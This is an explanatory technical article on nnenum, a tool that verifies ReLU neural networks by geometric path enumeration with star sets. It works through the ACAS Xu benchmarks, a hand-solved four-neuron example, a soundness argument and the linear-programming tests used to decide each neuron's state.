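# nnenum and geometric path enumeration for verifying ReLU neural networks

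## What does nnenum check, and which ideas does it rest on?

nnenum (pronounced "en-en-en-um") is a program for verifying neural networks. A user gives it a trained network, a range of inputs and a description of outputs that must never occur. nnenum then tries to prove that no input in the range leads to such an output, or else to find one that does. Its core method, geometric path enumeration, treats the whole range of inputs as one geometric shape and pushes that shape through the network layer by layer, cutting it in two wherever a neuron would switch on for some of the inputs and off for others.

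A proof is useful because testing covers only finitely many inputs, while a network accepts a continuum of them, and a bad input can lie between any two that were tested. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) made this point in *Reluplex* about ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, for which engineers had built a prototype out of 45 small neural networks. Earlier certification work had tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but even that many can miss a bad input. Katz and colleagues wrote a program, also called Reluplex, that proved several properties of these networks, and the 45 networks became a standard benchmark for later work.

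nnenum descends from a different line of work. In 2019 Tran, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues, in *Star-Based Reachability Analysis of Deep Neural Networks*, showed that a representation known as the star set makes it affordable to push exact sets through the ACAS Xu networks. Bak, Tran and colleagues (2020), in *Improved Geometric Path Enumeration for Verifying ReLU Neural Networks*, kept the method and made it much faster. The four authors of that paper are Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University, Hoang-Dung Tran, Kerianne Hobbs and Taylor Johnson; Bak wrote the tool. He followed it with *nnenum* (2021), a paper for the NASA Formal Methods symposium about the version that mixes exact splitting with approximation. Bak, in *nnenum*, the page that accompanies the public code, describes a Python program that reads networks in the common ONNX file format and uses GLPK, a free solver, for the optimization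 problems it meets along the way.

### The network and the question

A feedforward network is a chain of layers. Layer $i$ takes the vector $y_{i-1}$ from the layer before it, multiplies it by a matrix of weights $W_i$, adds a vector of biases $b_i$, and applies an activation function to each entry of the result:

$$x^{(i)} = W_i\,y_{i-1} + b_i, \qquad y_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(x^{(i)}), \qquad \mathrm{ReLU}(x) = \max(x, 0).$$

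For a network with $k$ layers, $y_0$ is the input and $y_k$ is the output. Many networks leave the ReLU off the last layer, which makes the analysis easier. Each entry of $x^{(i)}$ is the input to one neuron.

The multiply-and-add step is an affine map, so the difficulty comes only from the ReLU, or rectified linear unit, which leaves positive values unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Each ReLU neuron is therefore either on or off, and it is linear in each state. If the state of every neuron is fixed, the whole network is a single affine map.

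A path is one such assignment of "on" or "off" to every ReLU neuron that some input in the set under study produces. A network with $N$ neurons has at most $2^N$ paths. An ACAS Xu network has 300 neurons, so it has at most $2^{300}$ paths, or about $2 \times 10^{90}$. Bak (2020) noted this limit in a conference talk, *Geometric Path Enumeration Methods for Verifying ReLU Neural Networks*. The method depends on real counts being far lower. Bak and colleagues counted 484,555 paths on one of the harder ACAS Xu questions.

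A property specifies a set $\mathcal{I}$ of inputs of interest and a set $\mathcal{U}$ of unsafe outputs. Linear inequalities define both sets, so each is a polytope (a shape with flat sides). The verification problem is to decide whether any input in $\mathcal{I}$ produces an output in $\mathcal{U}$. If none does, the network is safe for that property. Otherwise it is unsafe, and a good verifier also returns a counterexample, a concrete input that anyone can run through the network to confirm the verdict. An instance consists of one network, one property and a time limit.

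Linear inequalities can express many properties. "Every pixel may change by at most $\delta$" describes a box, and "output 1 is the lowest of the five" is four inequalities. A property with an "or" takes several runs. For example, one of the ACAS Xu properties allows an intruder on either side of the aircraft, so Bak and colleagues split its input set into two boxes and checked each.

The problem is NP-complete. Roughly, a claimed violation is quick to check, but nobody knows a way of finding violations that stays fast in the worst case. Katz and colleagues argued this by building logic out of ReLUs. If $q_1, q_2, q_3$ are each 0 or 1, then

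$$1 - \max(0,\ 1 - q_1 - q_2 - q_3)$$

equals 1 when at least one of them is 1, and 0 otherwise, which is a logical "or". Add up one such unit per clause of a logical formula, and the sum reaches the number of clauses only if some choice of inputs satisfies the whole formula. Deciding whether such a choice exists is the classic hard problem known as 3-SAT.

The published proof had two gaps. Network inputs are real numbers, so the construction includes a small gadget to rule out values that are not close to 0 or 1, but at $x = 0.5$ the gadget outputs 0, which its constraint permits. The proof also put no limit on how many digits a violating input might need, so it did not establish that such an input can be checked quickly. Sälzer and Lange (2022) fixed both gaps in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* and showed that the problem stays hard even for networks with one hidden layer and one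 output.

Their repair of the "quick to check" half closely resembles path enumeration. They argue that guessing which linear piece each neuron is on reduces the problem to a linear program (LP), which means maximizing or minimizing a linear function under linear constraints. Computers can solve LPs in polynomial time, so the difficulty comes from the number of on/off patterns, and each pattern takes only modest work. For a fixed number of ReLUs, the whole problem can be solved in polynomial time.

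A verifier is sound if every "safe" verdict it gives is true, and complete if it always reaches a verdict given enough time. Exact analysis tracks only points that the network can produce, and it is both sound and complete. An overapproximation replaces the true set with a simpler one that contains it. If the larger set doesn't intersect $\mathcal{U}$, neither does the true set, so a "safe" verdict is still correct. If the larger set does intersect $\mathcal{U}$, the check is inconclusive, because the points in the intersection may be ones that the network never outputs.

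Tran and colleagues illustrate the trade-off between speed and precision with one ACAS Xu instance. An overapproximation finished in 0.08 seconds but could not determine whether the network was safe. Exact analysis proved it safe, but took about 15 seconds on 90 processor cores.

All of this assumes exact arithmetic, but nnenum computes in floating point. The algorithm is sound, but the program has a small risk of wrong answers from rounding errors. Bak and colleagues did not account for these errors, mostly because they lacked an LP solver that was fast and also controlled the direction of rounding. Several rival tools don't account for them either.

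### Zonotopes and star sets

To push sets through a network, the program must be able to apply an affine map to a set (for the weights and biases), optimize over it in a given direction (to find whether a neuron's input can be positive, negative or both), and intersect it with a half-space (to cut it where the neuron switches). A half-space is all the points on one side of a flat boundary, $\{x : d \cdot x \le e\}$.

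A polytope stored as a list of inequalities handles the last two operations well but the first badly. Computing its image under a general affine map requires converting between inequalities and corners, and nobody knows an efficient way to do that in high dimensions.

A zonotope avoids the conversion by keeping a simple shape and the map separate. It is the image of a box under an affine map:

$$Z = \{\,c + G\alpha \;:\; \alpha \in [-1,1]^p\,\}.$$

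The vector $c$ is the center, and the columns $g_1, \dots, g_p$ of the matrix $G$ are the generators. In the plane, a zonotope is a polygon whose opposite sides are parallel and equal, such as a parallelogram. Applying $x \mapsto Ax + b$ changes $c$ to $Ac + b$ and $G$ to $AG$, which is ordinary matrix multiplication. Optimization has a closed form:

$$\max_{x \in Z} v \cdot x \;=\; v \cdot c + \sum_{i=1}^{p} |v \cdot g_i|.$$

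To see why, write $v \cdot (c + G\alpha)$ as $v \cdot c + \sum_i \alpha_i (v \cdot g_i)$. Each $\alpha_i$ appears in one term only, so the best choice is $+1$ where $v \cdot g_i$ is positive and $-1$ where it is negative. The minimum is the same expression with a minus sign before the sum. (Bak and colleagues print the rule for the maximizing point with entries of $v$ where the generators should stand, so anyone coding from their paper should use the form above.)

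What a zonotope lacks is the cut. Every zonotope is symmetric about its center, and slicing a piece off usually destroys the symmetry.

A star set restores the missing operation by allowing any polytope $P$ in place of the box:

$$S = \{\,c + G\alpha \;:\; \alpha \in P\,\}.$$

Affine maps work exactly as before and leave $P$ alone. For the cut, substitute $x = c + G\alpha$ into $d \cdot x \le e$ and rearrange:

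$$(dG)\,\alpha \;\le\; e - d \cdot c.$$

This is one more linear inequality on $\alpha$, so the program appends it to the list that defines $P$. Optimizing over the star set takes more computation, because the variables $\alpha_i$ now constrain one another and the closed form no longer applies. Maximizing $v \cdot x$ requires solving an LP to maximize $(vG)\alpha$ over $P$, then adding $v \cdot c$.

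For example, the zonotope with center $c = (1, 0)$ and generators $(2, 1)$ and $(0, 1)$ has $x_1 = 1 + 2\alpha_1$ and $x_2 = \alpha_1 + \alpha_2$. The largest value of $x_1 + x_2$ over it is $1 + |3| + |1| = 5$. If we keep only the part where $x_2 \le 0$, the rule turns this condition into $\alpha_1 + \alpha_2 \le 0$, which cuts the square of $\alpha$ values along its diagonal and leaves a triangle. A star set represents the result exactly, with the same $c$ and $G$ and one extra inequality, but no zonotope can, because a triangle has no center of symmetry. The largest value of $x_1 + x_2$ is then 3, at $\alpha = (1, -1)$, while the closed form would still give 5.

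nnenum's starting star set has $c = 0$, $G$ equal to the identity matrix and $P = \mathcal{I}$. At the start, then, $\alpha$ simply is the network's input, and because affine maps never touch $P$, it remains the input all the way through the exact analysis. However wide the layers are, each LP has only as many variables as the network has inputs (five, for ACAS Xu), though every cut adds a constraint. It also means that counterexamples come almost for free. If the final set overlaps $\mathcal{U}$, the LP that detects the overlap returns a value of $\alpha$, and that value is an input that breaks the property.

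*NNV* (2020) traces star sets to pre-2019 work on simulation-based verification of large linear systems, where fast affine maps matter for the same reason. When Tran and colleagues ran exact analysis on 17 ACAS Xu neural network instances, star sets were on average more than 70 times faster than ordinary polytopes. The true factor is probably higher, because the polytope version hit its one-hour limit on seven of the 17.

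### ACAS Xu and the 180 instances

ACAS Xu gives an unmanned aircraft horizontal steering advice when another aircraft comes near. Its designers first computed the advice as a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, which is a concern for certified avionics hardware, and then trained neural networks to approximate the table in under 3 megabytes. Because the networks don't reproduce the table exactly, someone has to check that they still give appropriate advice.

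Each network has five inputs: the distance to the intruder, the angle to it, its heading relative to one's own, and the speeds of both aircraft. The previous advisory (five options) and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation (nine values from 0 to 100 seconds) determine which of 45 networks to use. The networks are usually labeled by these two values, so network 4-2 is for the fourth advisory and the second time value. Each network has six hidden layers of 50 ReLU neurons. Its five outputs are scores for "clear of conflict", weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right, and the lowest score determines the advisory.

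Katz and colleagues defined ten properties. Property 3 requires the network to command a turn, rather than advise "clear of conflict", if the intruder is directly ahead and flying toward the aircraft. It applies when the intruder is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, within 0.06 radians of dead ahead, and on a heading nearly opposite to the aircraft's, with the aircraft flying at least 980 feet per second and the intruder at least 960. The unsafe set consists of the outputs where the score for "clear of conflict" is less than or equal to each of the other four scores.

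Bak and colleagues measured their improvements on properties 1 to 4 across all 45 networks, a total of 180 instances. The verdicts below are tallied from their full results.

| Property | Encounter | Requirement on "clear of conflict" | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Intruder distant and much slower | Score at most 1,500 | 45 | 0 |
| 2 | Same as property 1 | Not the highest (worst) score | 6 | 39 |
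| 3 | Intruder ahead, flying toward the aircraft | Not the lowest (best) score | 42 | 3 |
| 4 | Intruder ahead, flying away more slowly | Not the lowest (best) score | 42 | 3 |

"Unsafe" here means only that the property fails. The many failures of property 2 turned out to be acceptable behavior, according to Katz and colleagues: the networks lean strongly toward repeating the previous advisory, even when the intruder is far away. The three failures each for properties 3 and 4 are on networks 1-7, 1-8 and 1-9, which the original definitions had left out. (The two papers also differ by one network on property 2. Of the 36 networks that Katz and colleagues tested, they report 35 violations; Bak and colleagues have 34 for the same 36.)

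Each of the 180 instances has a ten-minute limit, so running one configuration of the tool on all of them takes at most 30 hours. The main score is the number of instances that finish in time. The tests run on a laptop with a six-core 2.7 GHz Intel Xeon processor and 32 GB of memory.

Ten minutes was an ambitious limit for these questions. In 2017 Reluplex averaged about five minutes per network on property 4, but on property 1 it averaged more than two and a half hours and timed out on four networks. Much of that gap is probably due to the size of the input sets. Property 4 confines the intruder to a narrow cone ahead of the aircraft and fixes its heading, while properties 1 and 2 leave both angles unrestricted. A larger set is more likely to contain inputs on both sides of the point where a neuron switches.

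## How does path enumeration reach an exact answer?

Path enumeration runs a network on a set of points much as one would run it on a single point. It multiplies by the weights, adds the biases, then applies the ReLU to one entry at a time. When a neuron could be on for some points in the set and off for others, the program splits the set. Each part that reaches the output has therefore followed a single path, and no step needs approximation.

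### The loop and the step

Bak and colleagues write the procedure as two short algorithms. The outer one manages a waiting list of unfinished work. Each item on the list is a state with three parts: a layer number, a neuron number and a star set. The two numbers record how far the set has travelled. The list starts with a single item, the whole input set at layer 0. The inner algorithm, called `step`, takes one item and moves its set forward by one neuron. Condensed into one piece, they look like this:

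```
waiting = [(layer 0, between layers, input star set)]
while waiting is not empty:
    take (layer, neuron, S) from waiting
    if between layers:
        if this was the last layer:
            if S intersects the unsafe set: return UNSAFE
            else: discard S and go back to the top
        S = W*S + b, using the next layer's W and b
        neuron = 1
    find the possible signs of S in dimension `neuron`:
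        never negative -> leave S alone
        never positive -> set that dimension of S to 0
        both           -> T = copy of S
                          keep the part of S where it is >= 0
                          keep the part of T where it is <= 0
                          set that dimension of T to 0
                          put T on waiting, one neuron on
    put S on waiting, one neuron on
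return SAFE
```

The affine step happens once per layer and acts on the whole set. After that the neurons take their turns. Write $r_n$ for the $n$-th row of $G$. The input to neuron $n$ is then

$$x_n = c_n + r_n \cdot \alpha, \qquad \alpha \in P,$$

and its lower and upper bounds $l_n$ and $u_n$ are the minimum and maximum of this expression over $P$. Two LPs are enough to find them, though nnenum usually gets by with fewer.

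If $l_n \ge 0$, the neuron is on for the whole set, and the ReLU changes nothing. If $u_n \le 0$, the neuron is off for the whole set, so the program replaces $c_n$ and $r_n$ with zeros. This "projection to zero" is an affine map (the identity matrix with its $n$-th diagonal entry set to zero), so a star set can represent the result exactly. If $l_n < 0 < u_n$, the sign is undecided, and the program splits the set.

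When the program splits a set, it has to add the constraint $x_n \le 0$ to the "off" part before projecting it. After the projection, $x_n$ is 0 for every $\alpha$, so the constraint would become $0 \le 0$ and exclude nothing. Both parts include the boundary $x_n = 0$, but this overlap is harmless because the ReLU of 0 is 0 under either rule.

Most kinds of layer need no further steps. Convolution and average pooling are affine, so the affine step handles them. A last layer without a ReLU, as in the ACAS Xu networks, needs only the affine step and the final check. *Generalizing neural network verification to the family of piece-wise linear activation functions* (Antal, Ábrahám and Masara, 2025) extends the same scheme to any activation function made of straight pieces. The leaky ReLU, for example, multiplies negative values by a factor $\gamma$ instead of setting them to zero, so the "off"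 part multiplies $c_n$ and $r_n$ by $\gamma$ too.

The original version by Tran and colleagues computed the network's whole output before comparing it with the unsafe set. Bak and colleagues check each output set as soon as it is computed, so the program can stop at the first violation.

### A network with four neurons

Stony Brook AI Institute's *What Can we Prove About Neural Networks?* (2021), the slides of a seminar talk by Bak, contain an example small enough to do by hand. The network has two inputs and two layers of two ReLU neurons each. The input set is the box $x_1 \in [0.5, 1]$, $x_2 \in [0, 2]$. The first layer rotates the plane by 45 degrees, and the second shifts everything down by $\sqrt2/2$. With $h = \sqrt2/2 \approx 0.707$,

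$$W_1 = \begin{pmatrix} h & -h \\ h & h \end{pmatrix},\quad b_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix},\quad b_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ -h \end{pmatrix}.$$

Here $\alpha$ is the input $(x_1, x_2)$, and $P$ starts as the box. After the first affine step, $G = W_1$ and the two neurons receive $h(x_1 - x_2)$ and $h(x_1 + x_2)$.

The first neuron's input ranges from $-1.061$, at the corner $(0.5, 2)$, to $0.707$, at $(1, 0)$. Because it can be negative or positive, the program splits the set in two. The neuron is off when $h\alpha_1 - h\alpha_2 \le 0$, which is equivalent to $x_1 \le x_2$. Region A is the part with $x_1 \ge x_2$, and region B is the part with $x_1 \le x_2$. The program then sets the first coordinate to zero in B, which flattens the set there onto the vertical axis.

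The second neuron is on in both regions. Even at the corner of the box nearest the origin, $(0.5, 0)$, it receives $0.354$.

The first neuron in the second layer receives the output of the first neuron in the first layer. In A this is $h(x_1 - x_2)$, which the earlier cut made non-negative, and in B it is always 0, so neither region splits here.

The last neuron receives $h(x_1 + x_2 - 1)$ in both regions. In A the value runs from $-0.354$ to $0.707$, so A splits along the line $x_1 + x_2 = 1$. In B the lowest value is exactly 0, at the point $(0.5, 0.5)$, so the neuron counts as on. (In floating point such a tie can go either way. A needless split would create a set containing that one input, and cost a little time.)

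The bounds in full are:

| Layer and neuron | Region | Neuron's input | Lowest value | Highest value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, first | Whole box | $h(x_1 - x_2)$ | −1.061 at (0.5, 2) | 0.707 at (1, 0) | Split along $x_1 = x_2$ |
| 1, second | A | $h(x_1 + x_2)$ | 0.354 at (0.5, 0) | 1.414 at (1, 1) | On |
| 1, second | B | $h(x_1 + x_2)$ | 0.707 at (0.5, 0.5) | 2.121 at (1, 2) | On |
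| 2, first | A | $h(x_1 - x_2)$ | 0 at any point with $x_1 = x_2$ | 0.707 at (1, 0) | On |
| 2, first | B | 0 | 0 | 0 | On (always zero) |
| 2, second | A | $h(x_1 + x_2 - 1)$ | −0.354 at (0.5, 0) | 0.707 at (1, 1) | Split along $x_1 + x_2 = 1$ |
| 2, second | B | $h(x_1 + x_2 - 1)$ | 0 at (0.5, 0.5) | 1.414 at (1, 2) | On |

Three sets reach the output. A-on and A-off are the parts of A where the last neuron is on and off.

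| Region | Path (four neurons in order) | Corners of the input region | Output $(y_1, y_2)$ | Shape of the output set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-on | on, on, on, on | (1, 0), (1, 1), (0.5, 0.5) | $(h(x_1 - x_2),\ h(x_1 + x_2 - 1))$ | Triangle with corners (0.707, 0), (0, 0.707), (0, 0) |
| A-off | on, on, on, off | (0.5, 0), (1, 0), (0.5, 0.5) | $(h(x_1 - x_2),\ 0)$ | Segment from (0, 0) to (0.707, 0) |
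| B | off, on, on, on | (0.5, 0.5), (1, 1), (1, 2), (0.5, 2) | $(0,\ h(x_1 + x_2 - 1))$ | Segment from (0, 0) to (0, 1.414) |

Four neurons allow $2^4 = 16$ on/off patterns, and this box of inputs produces three of them. The three input regions have areas 1/4, 1/8 and 5/8, which add up to the area of the box. The output sets overlap because the segment from A-off is the bottom edge of the triangle from A-on. The complete output is therefore a triangle with a thin spike rising from its top corner.

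### Every cut is a condition on the input

Both cuts in the example were inequalities on $x_1$ and $x_2$, although the second happened after a rotation, a ReLU and a shift. Exact analysis can always write a cut as an inequality on the input, because within one region every neuron processed so far has a fixed state, and each value computed from those neurons is an affine function of the input. A condition such as "this neuron in layer six receives at most zero" is then a single linear inequality on the input, which the rule for cutting a star set computes. The inequality is valid only inside that region, because in another region the same neuron computes a different affine function, as the first neuron of layer two does in A and B.

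Like the affine step, the projection does not change $P$, so the polytope gains one inequality for each split along its own path and no new variables. In the example, the box contributes four inequalities, so region B ends with five and the two parts of A end with six each.

Tran and colleagues give a general bound on the size of each final check. For a network with $N$ neurons, $m$ inputs, $p$ inequalities on the input and $s$ on the output, the check is an LP with $m$ variables and at most $N + p + s$ constraints. For ACAS Xu property 3, that means five variables and at most $300 + 10 + 4 = 314$ constraints, which is small for an LP solver. Antal and colleagues ran exact analysis of property 4 on 13 of the ACAS Xu networks, and the star sets had five variables in every case. Their approximate analysis, which adds a variable at each undecided neuron, ended with between 33 and 102 variables.

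*Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2019), a survey with reference implementations, includes an earlier form of the method called ExactReach. It performs the same enumeration but can use ordinary polytopes in the space of the current layer. That space has 50 dimensions for an ACAS Xu hidden layer, and every affine step on these polytopes requires the slow conversion between inequalities and corners.

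Storing the cuts on the input also preserves information that the ReLU destroys. In the example, the ReLU flattens region B into a segment, so many different inputs end up at the same point and can't be recovered from the segment alone. The star set keeps this information because the flattening changes $G$ but not $P$.

Teuber, Kleine Büning and colleagues (2021), in *Geometric Path Enumeration for Equivalence Verification of Neural Networks*, put this to a different use: proving that two networks, such as an original and a compressed copy, give nearly the same outputs. They push the input set through one network, then take the polytope of each finished star set as an input set for the other. At the end, both outputs are affine functions of the same $\alpha$ over the same polytope. With $(c_R, G_R)$ from one network and $(c_T, G_T)$ from the other, the difference between the outputs is

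$$(c_R - c_T) + (G_R - G_T)\,\alpha,$$

and a few LPs find how large it can get. They could, in principle, have joined the two networks into one big one and run the ordinary algorithm, but the weight matrices would have been much larger.

### From an unsafe output back to an input

Bak's example only computes the output sets, so suppose that outputs with $y_2 \ge 1$ are unsafe. In A-on, $y_2$ never exceeds 0.707, and in A-off it is always 0, so both regions are safe. In B, the unsafe condition becomes $h(x_1 + x_2 - 1) \ge 1$, which is $x_1 + x_2 \ge 1 + \sqrt2 \approx 2.414$. The program adds this inequality to the five that define B and uses an LP solver to find any point that satisfies all six. One such point is $(1, 2)$.

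Running this input through the network confirms the result. The rotation gives $(-0.707, 2.121)$, the ReLU gives $(0, 2.121)$, and the shift gives $(0, 1.414)$, which is unsafe.

The six inequalities describe the full set of bad inputs, which is the four-sided region with corners $(1, 1.414)$, $(1, 2)$, $(0.5, 2)$ and $(0.5, 1.914)$, about 17% of the box. Tran and colleagues point out that exact analysis yields the complete set of counterexamples for any network, as the union of such regions over all the paths that reach the unsafe set. They tried it on ACAS Xu network 2-8 with a modified version of property 3. Of the 421 star sets at the output, 60 reached the unsafe region, and building the full set of bad inputs from them took about one second. nnenum's loop stops at the first violation, so it normally returns one input for an unsafe instance. The enumeration must run to the end to produce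 the complete set.

Antal and colleagues carried out the same recovery on a small thermostat controller, a network with 20 ReLU neurons and a final on/off output. The controller should switch the heater off if it is running when the room is between 22 and 23 degrees. Exact analysis produced four star sets and found a violation. When they ran the network on one input from the counterexample set, the network left the heater on.

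Any method that wraps the whole output in one convex set (a set that contains the straight line between any two of its points) can also fail to prove that a safe network is safe. Take the four-neuron network again, with a new unsafe set defined by $y_1 \ge 0.3$ and $y_2 \ge 0.6$. The network is safe. In B, $y_1$ is 0, and in A-off, $y_2$ is 0. In A-on, the two outputs add up to $h(2x_1 - 1)$, which is at most 0.707, while an unsafe output would need a sum of at least 0.9. But any convex set that contains both the triangle and the spike must also contain the unsafe point $(0.3, 0.6)$, so even the tightest one can't prove the network safe. Enumeration proves it with three LPs, none of which has a solution.

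### Why the verdict is correct

The argument rests on two facts that hold at every moment while the program runs, assuming exact arithmetic.

- For every state on the waiting list and every $\alpha$ in its polytope $P$, the vector $c + G\alpha$ is exactly what the network has computed at that point when run on input $\alpha$.
- The polytopes on the waiting list, together with those of the sets that have already reached the output, cover the whole input set $\mathcal{I}$.

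Both hold at the start, because $c + G\alpha = \alpha$ and $P = \mathcal{I}$, and `step` preserves them. The affine step applies the layer's affine map to $c + G\alpha$ and leaves $P$ unchanged. If a neuron is on for the whole set, the ReLU leaves its value unchanged. If it is off for the whole set, the ReLU and the projection both set its value to zero. In a split, each part falls under one of these two cases, and every $\alpha$ in the old polytope satisfies at least one of the two new constraints, so no input is lost.

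Teuber and colleagues define exact propagation by the same two conditions and use them to prove that their comparison of two networks is correct. Antal and colleagues give proofs for the individual star-set operations.

The program returns "safe" only when the waiting list is empty and no finished set intersects $\mathcal{U}$. The finished polytopes then cover $\mathcal{I}$, and on each one the star set gives the network's true outputs, so no input in $\mathcal{I}$ leads to $\mathcal{U}$ and the verdict is sound. An "unsafe" verdict is also sound, because the final LP returns an input $\alpha$ whose true output lies in $\mathcal{U}$.

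Completeness also requires the program to stop. Each call to `step` takes one state off the list and puts back at most two, both further along in the network. A network has finitely many neurons, so every state eventually reaches the output and leaves the list. With $N$ neurons and $K$ paths, the program makes at most $K(N + 1)$ calls. For the four-neuron network, this bound is 15, but the program makes only 10 calls because the paths share their first steps.

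Matching path counts also provide some empirical support. On ACAS Xu property 9, nnenum and NNV, the older MATLAB implementation, both reported 338,600 paths. The two programs share some authors, so this is weaker than a fully independent check, but a bug that lost or duplicated sets in one of them would probably have made the counts differ.

### How many paths there are

Splitting at a neuron can at most double the number of sets, so $N$ neurons give at most $2^N$ paths. No smaller limit holds for all networks. In a network with $N$ inputs, each between −1 and 1, and a single layer of $N$ neurons that each receive a different input, every pattern of signs occurs, so there are exactly $2^N$ paths.

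Each split turns one set into two, so the actual number of paths is one more than the number of splits. The program splits a set only when it has found that a neuron's input takes values on both sides of zero within that set. Neither part is therefore empty, and each set that reaches the end represents a path that some input takes.

Measured counts for the 300-neuron ACAS Xu networks are tiny next to $2^{300}$. The last column below is the base-2 logarithm of the count, which is the number of splits that each path would meet if the splits were spread evenly. (For uneven splits the average over the paths is higher.)

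| ACAS Xu question | Counted by | Paths | Splits per path, if even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modified property 3, network 2-8 | Tran and colleagues | 421 | 9 |
| Property 4, 13 networks | Antal and colleagues | 542 to 13,143 | 9 to 14 |
| Property 9, network 3-3 | Bak and colleagues | 338,600 | 18 |
| Property 2, network 4-2 | Bak and colleagues | 484,555 | 19 |
| Property 7, network 1-9 | Bak and colleagues | Hundreds of millions before the first violation | At least 27 |

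The geometry of the input space explains much of the gap. Drammis, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Parallel Algorithms for Exact Enumeration of Deep Neural Network Activation Regions*, describe a ReLU network as a division of its input space into convex regions, with one affine map on each. Paths correspond to those regions that overlap the input set. In the first layer, each neuron switches along a flat boundary, and a standard result in geometry limits how many pieces $n$ flat boundaries can cut out of a space with $p$ dimensions:

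$$\sum_{i=0}^{p} \binom{n}{i}.$$

For 50 neurons and five inputs, the sum is 2,369,936, while $2^{50}$ is about $10^{15}$. Inside each piece, the next layer's neurons again have flat boundaries, so the same limit applies to each layer. Multiplying the limits for all six hidden layers gives at most about $2 \times 10^{38}$ paths, compared with $2 \times 10^{90}$ from the simple bound. This is still far too large to be a useful guarantee, but it is much smaller than the simple bound because the network has few inputs. With as many inputs as neurons, the sum is $2^n$, the same as the simple bound.

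The rest comes from where the boundaries lie. In the four-neuron example, the second neuron of layer one switches along the line $x_1 + x_2 = 0$, which misses the input box. A smaller input set meets fewer boundaries, and each split makes the sets smaller, so neurons later on a path are more likely to have a fixed sign. Neurons can also repeat one another, as when the first split fixes the sign of the quantity that the first neuron of layer two tests.

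Antal and colleagues' figures show how strongly the input set affects the number of paths. For the same 13 networks and property 4, they removed the upper limit on one of the five inputs, the aircraft's own speed. The number of paths rose on every network, by a factor of 1.8 to 18. On network 1-3, for example, it rose from 9,837 to 95,003. Property 7, at the bottom of the table, is the extreme case, because its input set is the entire input space.

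More inputs can make exact analysis harder even when the network has fewer neurons. Tran and colleagues ran exact analysis on an image classifier with 140 neurons, less than half as many as an ACAS Xu network, but with 784 inputs, one for each pixel of a handwritten digit. They proved that the classification stayed the same when every pixel changed by up to 0.0058 on the normalized scale. For larger changes, the analysis produced so many sets that the program ran out of memory.

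## How many linear programs does each neuron need?

Finding each neuron's possible signs takes most of the running time, because an exact answer requires solving linear programs (LPs). In his 2020 talk, Bak described unnecessary copying of sets as the tool's first bottleneck and the LPs that find each neuron's input bounds as the next.

The affine step is cheap by comparison. Between two hidden layers of an ACAS Xu network, the program multiplies a 50-by-50 weight matrix by the 50-by-5 matrix $G$ and by the center $c$. That is 15,000 multiplications, or 300 per neuron, and the number never changes. An LP has no fixed price, because the solver has to search for the best point, and it needs a separate search for each neuron. The searches also multiply with the paths. With 300 neurons on each, the 484,555 paths of property 2 on network 4-2 allow up to 145 million sign tests. (The true number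 is lower, since paths share their early steps.)

### From two LPs to one

Bak and colleagues call their simplest test Copy. The program makes two copies of the star set, adds the constraint $x_n \le 0$ to one and $x_n \ge 0$ to the other, and uses the LP solver to check whether each copy still contains a point. The neuron splits the set if both do, and its sign is fixed if only one does.

As written, Copy also splits on ties, where a neuron's input is exactly 0. In region B of the four-neuron network, the first neuron of layer two always receives 0. Zero satisfies both constraints, so the program would continue with two identical sets. The verdict would still be right, but the program would do the rest of the work for B twice. Ties are presumably rare in a trained network, where each neuron adds up many weighted values and a bias.

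The second test, Bounds, leaves the set unchanged and solves two LPs over it, one for each bound, $l_n$ and $u_n$. Tran and colleagues recommended this in their 2019 paper but didn't measure the benefit. Bounds avoids the copying and the extra constraints, but it computes two exact numbers when the program only needs their signs, so it isn't obviously faster.

The verifier often needs only one of the signs, since either $l_n \ge 0$ or $u_n \le 0$ is enough to determine the neuron's state. It could therefore compute the lower bound first and stop if the result is non-negative. But starting with the lower bound is a guess, and if the neuron is off, the verifier still has to solve the second LP.

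Sim, the third test, replaces the guess with information. Each state on the waiting list carries one concrete point of its star set, which acts as a witness: its value at neuron $n$ proves that the set contains at least one input with that sign. The starting point can be the center of the input box, or any point an LP solver finds if the input set isn't a box. The program applies every affine step and every projection to the point as well as to the set. When it reaches neuron $n$, it reads off the point's value and checks the opposite side:

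- If the value is positive, the program computes only $l_n$. The neuron is on if $l_n \ge 0$, and the set splits if $l_n < 0$.
- If the value is negative, the program computes only $u_n$. The neuron is off if $u_n \le 0$, and the set splits if $u_n > 0$.
- If the value is exactly zero, it is no evidence for either side, and the program may need both bounds.

To see why this is correct, suppose the witness has a positive value. If $l_n \ge 0$, no point in the set has a negative value, so "on" is right. If $l_n < 0$, the LP has found a point with a negative value, and since the witness has a positive one, the set lies on both sides of zero. The same argument with the signs reversed applies when the witness has a negative value.

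All of this depends on the witness being in the set, but after a split the old witness lies in only one of the two parts. The LP that revealed the split supplies a witness for the other part, because its solution is a point where the neuron's input has the opposite sign. The program therefore needs no extra LP to give each part a witness.

For example, the center of the four-neuron network's input box is $(0.75, 1)$, which lies in region B. The first LP has its maximum at $(1, 0)$, which becomes the witness for region A. The table gives witnesses as network inputs.

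| Layer and neuron | Region | Witness | Its value at the neuron | LPs solved | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, first | Whole box | (0.75, 1) | −0.177 | Maximum: 0.707 | Split |
| 1, second | A | (1, 0) | 0.707 | Minimum: 0.354 | On |
| 1, second | B | (0.75, 1) | 1.237 | Minimum: 0.707 | On |
| 2, first | A | (1, 0) | 0.707 | Minimum: 0 | On |
| 2, first | B | (0.75, 1) | 0 | Minimum: 0; maximum: 0 | On (always zero) |
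| 2, second | A | (1, 0) | 0 | Minimum: −0.354; maximum: 0.707 | Split |
| 2, second | B | (0.75, 1) | 0.530 | Minimum: 0 | On |

Sim needs nine LPs here, against 14 for Bounds. The zero-valued exception comes up twice, which is more than one should expect in practice. In region A it is bad luck, as the witness $(1, 0)$ happens to lie on the line $x_1 + x_2 = 1$ where the last neuron switches. In region B the neuron's input is 0 everywhere, so every possible witness would have the same problem. (There the program could stop after the minimum, since a lower bound of 0 already settles the matter. That would bring the total down to eight.)

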